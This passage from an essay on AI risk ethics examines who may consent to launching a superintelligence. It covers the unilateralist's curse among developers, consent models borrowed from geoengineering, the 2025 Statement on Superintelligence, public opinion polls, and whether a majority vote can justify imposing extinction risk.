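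The cautious rule is too strong if it lets one nervous person decide for the whole world. It is more convincing when applied to people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, because a company can't assume that they are as willing to take risks as its founders. These people include two billion children and most of the adults whom no one has asked.

### Letting the builders decide

According to Häggström, the founders of DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI began partly because its founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI began because their founders distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have sincerely believed that the world would be safer if it got there first. As a result, four companies could each decide to launch a superintelligence, instead of one.

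Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is dangerous even if everyone means well. Suppose five developers have each built a superintelligence that is not safe to launch. Each studies the evidence honestly and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a launch would be safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one launches is 41%. In general, with N developers and a chance p of error for each, the chance of a mistaken launch is

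1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 20 developers it is 88%. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. When anybody can launch, the most optimistic person makes the decision, and that person is usually too optimistic. The winner of an auction often has a similar problem, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

In 1859 many people in Australia could have released wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few would do little harm and make the place feel more like home, so he imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

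The 41% figure depends on the developers making independent mistakes. AI companies read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff, so they would often make the same mistakes. If they always did, five developers would be no more dangerous than one, and the chance would stay at 10%. The true figure is probably in between. But the example also assumes that all five care only about the common good. Real companies want to beat their rivals and repay their investors, which would probably raise each one's chance of error above 10%.

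A developer who knows about the curse can partly correct for it. She should ask what it would mean if she were the only one who thought a launch was safe, since that is when her decision changes the outcome. In one version of the model, an agent acting alone should go ahead if the plan looks better than doing nothing. If four agents could each go ahead, each should do so only if the plan looks better than doing nothing by at least the size of a typical error in judgement.

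A vote among the developers would work better. If three of the five had to agree, the chance of a mistaken launch in the example would fall from 41% to 0.9%. Developers in the minority could still believe they were right, as long as they obeyed the result. Molecular biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

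The people who can launch a superintelligence are not a representative sample of those who understand it. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to carry out a project only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. An engineer who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous may never join a company that is building it, so she would have no say in a vote among developers. They also suggest there may be a moral case for including everyone affected in the decision. If two of three developers favoured a launch but almost all of the millions it would affect opposed it, a vote among the three would hardly justify going ahead.

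One objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The authors reply that we may remember such successes better than the failures. Ellsberg's example is also a weak precedent for launching an AI, because a country can survive a bad leak.

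The curse also works in reverse when anybody can stop a project. Suppose a launch would be safe, and five governments each have a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. There is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. This is another reason not to give everyone a veto, although the two mistakes are not equally bad. Extinction is permanent, whereas governments can later allow a launch they wrongly blocked, though too late for the people who died in the meantime.

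### Majority consent and geoengineering

Häggström asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's people. In practice, he says, this would take elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met. He would want such consent even for a superintelligence that killed nobody, because it would still transform everyone's work and society.

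For comparison, he cites the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong on geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. A country might spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This could help some regions and harm others, and nobody could opt out. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considers three kinds of consent.

Explicit consent would mean asking each person, which is impossible in practice, and somebody would certainly refuse. Implied consent would mean inferring agreement from similar risks that people already accept, or from what they buy. But people may accept a risk at work that they would reject if a government imposed it, and geoengineering may be too uncertain to compare with anything else. Wong also worries that this approach lets experts decide what everyone has agreed to. Hypothetical consent has the weakness already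 described, that people who would have agreed have not actually done so.

Wong does not choose between the three. He argues that the kind of consent people demand depends on their idea of democracy. Someone who thinks citizens should take part directly in decisions will want explicit consent, while someone who trusts elected representatives may accept less. David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer take the second view. They would accept a decision on geoengineering if the institutions making it were legitimate, represented everyone affected and respected those people's moral rights.

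That is a sensible standard, but superintelligence would not meet it today. As Robert Sparrow argued about animal organ transplants, no institution has the democratic authority to consent for the whole world. The requirement to respect moral rights also means that a vote isn't enough. We would still have to know whether a launch violated the neighbour's rights before we could say a parliament was entitled to approve it.

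A world referendum would be difficult but not absurd. About 640 million people voted in India's 2024 election, which took six weeks, and a vote of all the world's adults would be about nine times as large. The greater obstacle is that many governments would not let their citizens vote freely.

Countries don't need a global vote to stop their own companies from launching a risky AI. A country may restrain people under its control from endangering others. American voters can therefore forbid an American company to launch, but they can't authorise it to endanger people in Kenya. So a ban needs less democratic authority than a launch, even though it would also disappoint some patients in Kenya.

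### The Statement on Superintelligence

Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a call to ban superintelligence, in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published it on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). For the ban to be lifted, scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the project must have "strong public buy-in".

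The early signatories had little in common politically. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter.

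The two conditions, scientific agreement and public approval, address the two things people disagree about. Scientists can say how large the danger is, or at least whether they agree about it. They have no special authority on how much danger is worth accepting for a longer life, so the public should have a say in that. If people voted without scientific agreement, the result might only reflect which side advertised better. Leaving the decision to scientists alone would put the neighbour's fate in the hands of people who might be much bolder than she is.

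The statement is vague about how anyone would know that its conditions had been met. "Strong" might mean 55% support or 90%, and the public might be the voters of one country or of every country. The statement also makes prohibition the default, so the ban would stay in place if the public were evenly divided. The man would call this default biased against him. The default is defensible if exposing people to a risk of death needs a stronger justification than failing to rescue them, but someone who rejects that distinction will see no reason to favour either side.

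### What people say in surveys

The Future of Life Institute also paid for a poll of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the main results. In the institute's wording, 64% think superhuman AI should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% want robust regulation, and only 5% support the present course of fast, unregulated development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds that 30% think superhuman AI should never be developed.

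The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to count everyone who did not choose the 5% answer, which could include people with no opinion. The 64% is more useful, though it comes from an organisation that was campaigning for the same policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports in its longer analysis that most people expect superhuman AI to arrive anyway, but people who think they can't stop something have not consented to it.

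American adults also want someone to monitor the companies. Another nationally representative survey of 2,000 adults, by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of the research organisation RAND, found very strong support for monitoring powerful AI.

Small changes in wording can change poll results considerably. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 American adults about pausing some AI research. Its question included the views of technology leaders who opposed a pause, and 51% supported one. YouGov had recently found support of between 58% and 61%, depending on the wording. The gap was much larger on whether AI would do more good than harm. In the Rethink Priorities poll 48% expected more good, compared with only 9% in a Monmouth University poll that used the phrase "computers that can think for themselves". The two polls also offered different answers to choose from. Rethink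 Priorities warned that on such an unfamiliar subject people may give "pseudo-opinions", formed on the spot when they are asked.

The choice of people to ask can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Before the event, the average answer was about 50%, compared with 16% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most, though the gap may also reflect the organisers' slight changes to the question and advances in AI since 2023. A company that polled only its own customers could easily get an unusually low estimate.

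None of these figures shows what chance of extinction people would accept in return for cures or a much longer life. The Institute for Security and Technology survey described earlier asked for a threshold, but the benefit in its question was American leadership in AI. Häggström guesses that most people would reject even 1%. One of his readers replied that they would certainly accept 1% and would think seriously about 20%. The reader also suggested a study to find out what others would accept, but there seems to be no good one yet.

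In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, the oldest group was the most in favour of a pause. This is a little surprising, because older people should be the keenest to hurry if people think mainly about their own lifespans, as in Bostrom's model. Yet older people seem to worry less about extinction in general. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. Perhaps older people trust new technology less. They may also not have been thinking about cures, since neither poll presented cures as a possible benefit.

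Illness probably has a stronger effect than age. In a 1990 study, the British oncologist Maurice Slevin and his colleagues asked people what chance of a cure would make a gruelling course of chemotherapy worthwhile. The typical cancer patient would accept it for a 1% chance, while the typical healthy person wanted 50%. This is good evidence that healthy people are poor judges of what they would want if they were dying, and the neighbour's own answer might change if she fell ill. But the researchers asked patients only about side effects they would suffer themselves, not whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for the same chance.

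A better survey would ask sick and healthy people in many countries about several levels of risk, tell them that the risk falls on everyone, and offer waiting for a safer launch as an option. Even then, the results would be a guide for governments and not a form of consent. Someone who tells a pollster that 5% sounds acceptable hasn't authorised anyone to impose that risk, certainly not on other people. The existing polls are good enough to show that no company can claim to have the American public's agreement, but they can't be used to set a limit, and they don't cover the other 96% of humanity.

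### Can a majority accept the risk for everyone?

Suppose the world did vote, and 60% of the six billion people aged 15 or over approved a launch with a 1% risk. The other 2.4 billion would have voted against it or not voted. In expectation, the launch would kill 24 million of them, along with 20 million children who had no vote.

The majority couldn't waive these people's claims, because each claim belongs to the person it protects. It could only decide that the claims should be overridden. Majorities often do this. A town may vote for a new road knowing that somebody will eventually die on it, or vote for a nuclear reactor despite some residents' objections. We don't usually think the town has wronged those residents.

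Few people think a town may vote to play Russian roulette with its residents, even if every resident faces the same odds and most are in favour. A fair vote is a good way to choose among the things a government may do to people, but it doesn't make other things permissible. Roads and reactors are acceptable partly because the danger to each person is small and voters can change their minds. Neither is true of an AI launch with a 1% risk.

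Military conscription is a better precedent for the gamble. In August 1941 the US House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to keep conscripts in the army longer. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, most of them conscripts, and roughly one in 40 died. So a democracy has imposed that risk on millions of people, many of them unwilling, and most Americans still think it was right to do so. A defender of the gamble could say that ageing kills far more people than any army, and that everyone should share the danger of defeating it.

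This is a serious argument, because it shows that a vote can sometimes override a person's claim not to be exposed to a high risk of death. But most people who defend conscription do so only when a country has no safer way to protect itself. The American government also exempted children and let many conscientious objectors do other work. A launch would exempt nobody, and for now it is safer to wait while researchers reduce the danger. If research stopped helping, the comparison with conscription would be much stronger.

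Losing an election is usually bearable partly because the losers can try to win the next one. If a majority voted for the gamble and the launch went wrong, there would be no next vote. Many countries require more than a bare majority to change their constitutions, and it would be strange to require less before risking the survival of everyone in them. A threshold of two-thirds or four-fifths would protect the neighbour better than 51%, though it still wouldn't give her the veto she might want.

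### Does a vote against the gamble treat the dying fairly?

The man could lose a vote too, and he has reason to think he always would. Fewer than one in a hundred people die in any year, so those who can't wait are a small minority at every election. The healthy majority can vote for delay with little harm to themselves.

Giving everyone one vote ignores how much each person has at stake. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. In the earlier example of a year's wait that removes a 10% risk, waiting lowers a very sick patient's chance of living to benefit from the AI by 20 percentage points and raises a healthy thirty-year-old's by about 10. The patient has about twice as much at stake, so on this view he should have about two votes to her one. Even if all of the year's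 62 million deaths fell among people as sick as he is, there would be only about 200 million such people, and with double votes they would have less than 7% of the total. The patient would still be outvoted, but he couldn't say that the others had ignored how much he had at stake.

Voters who refuse a man a rescue that would seriously endanger his neighbour do not wrong him in the way they might wrong her by allowing it. He loses a hope of being saved, but he had no right to a rescue that put her in such danger. However, a majority has no more authority to deny him a treatment that endangers nobody else than it has to gamble with her life.

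Voters can at least repeal a ban, and a law that expired unless they renewed it would force them to look at the evidence again. That would matter to the neighbour in forty years' time, when she may be ill herself. But even if the law ran for only two years, the man would probably die before it came up for renewal.
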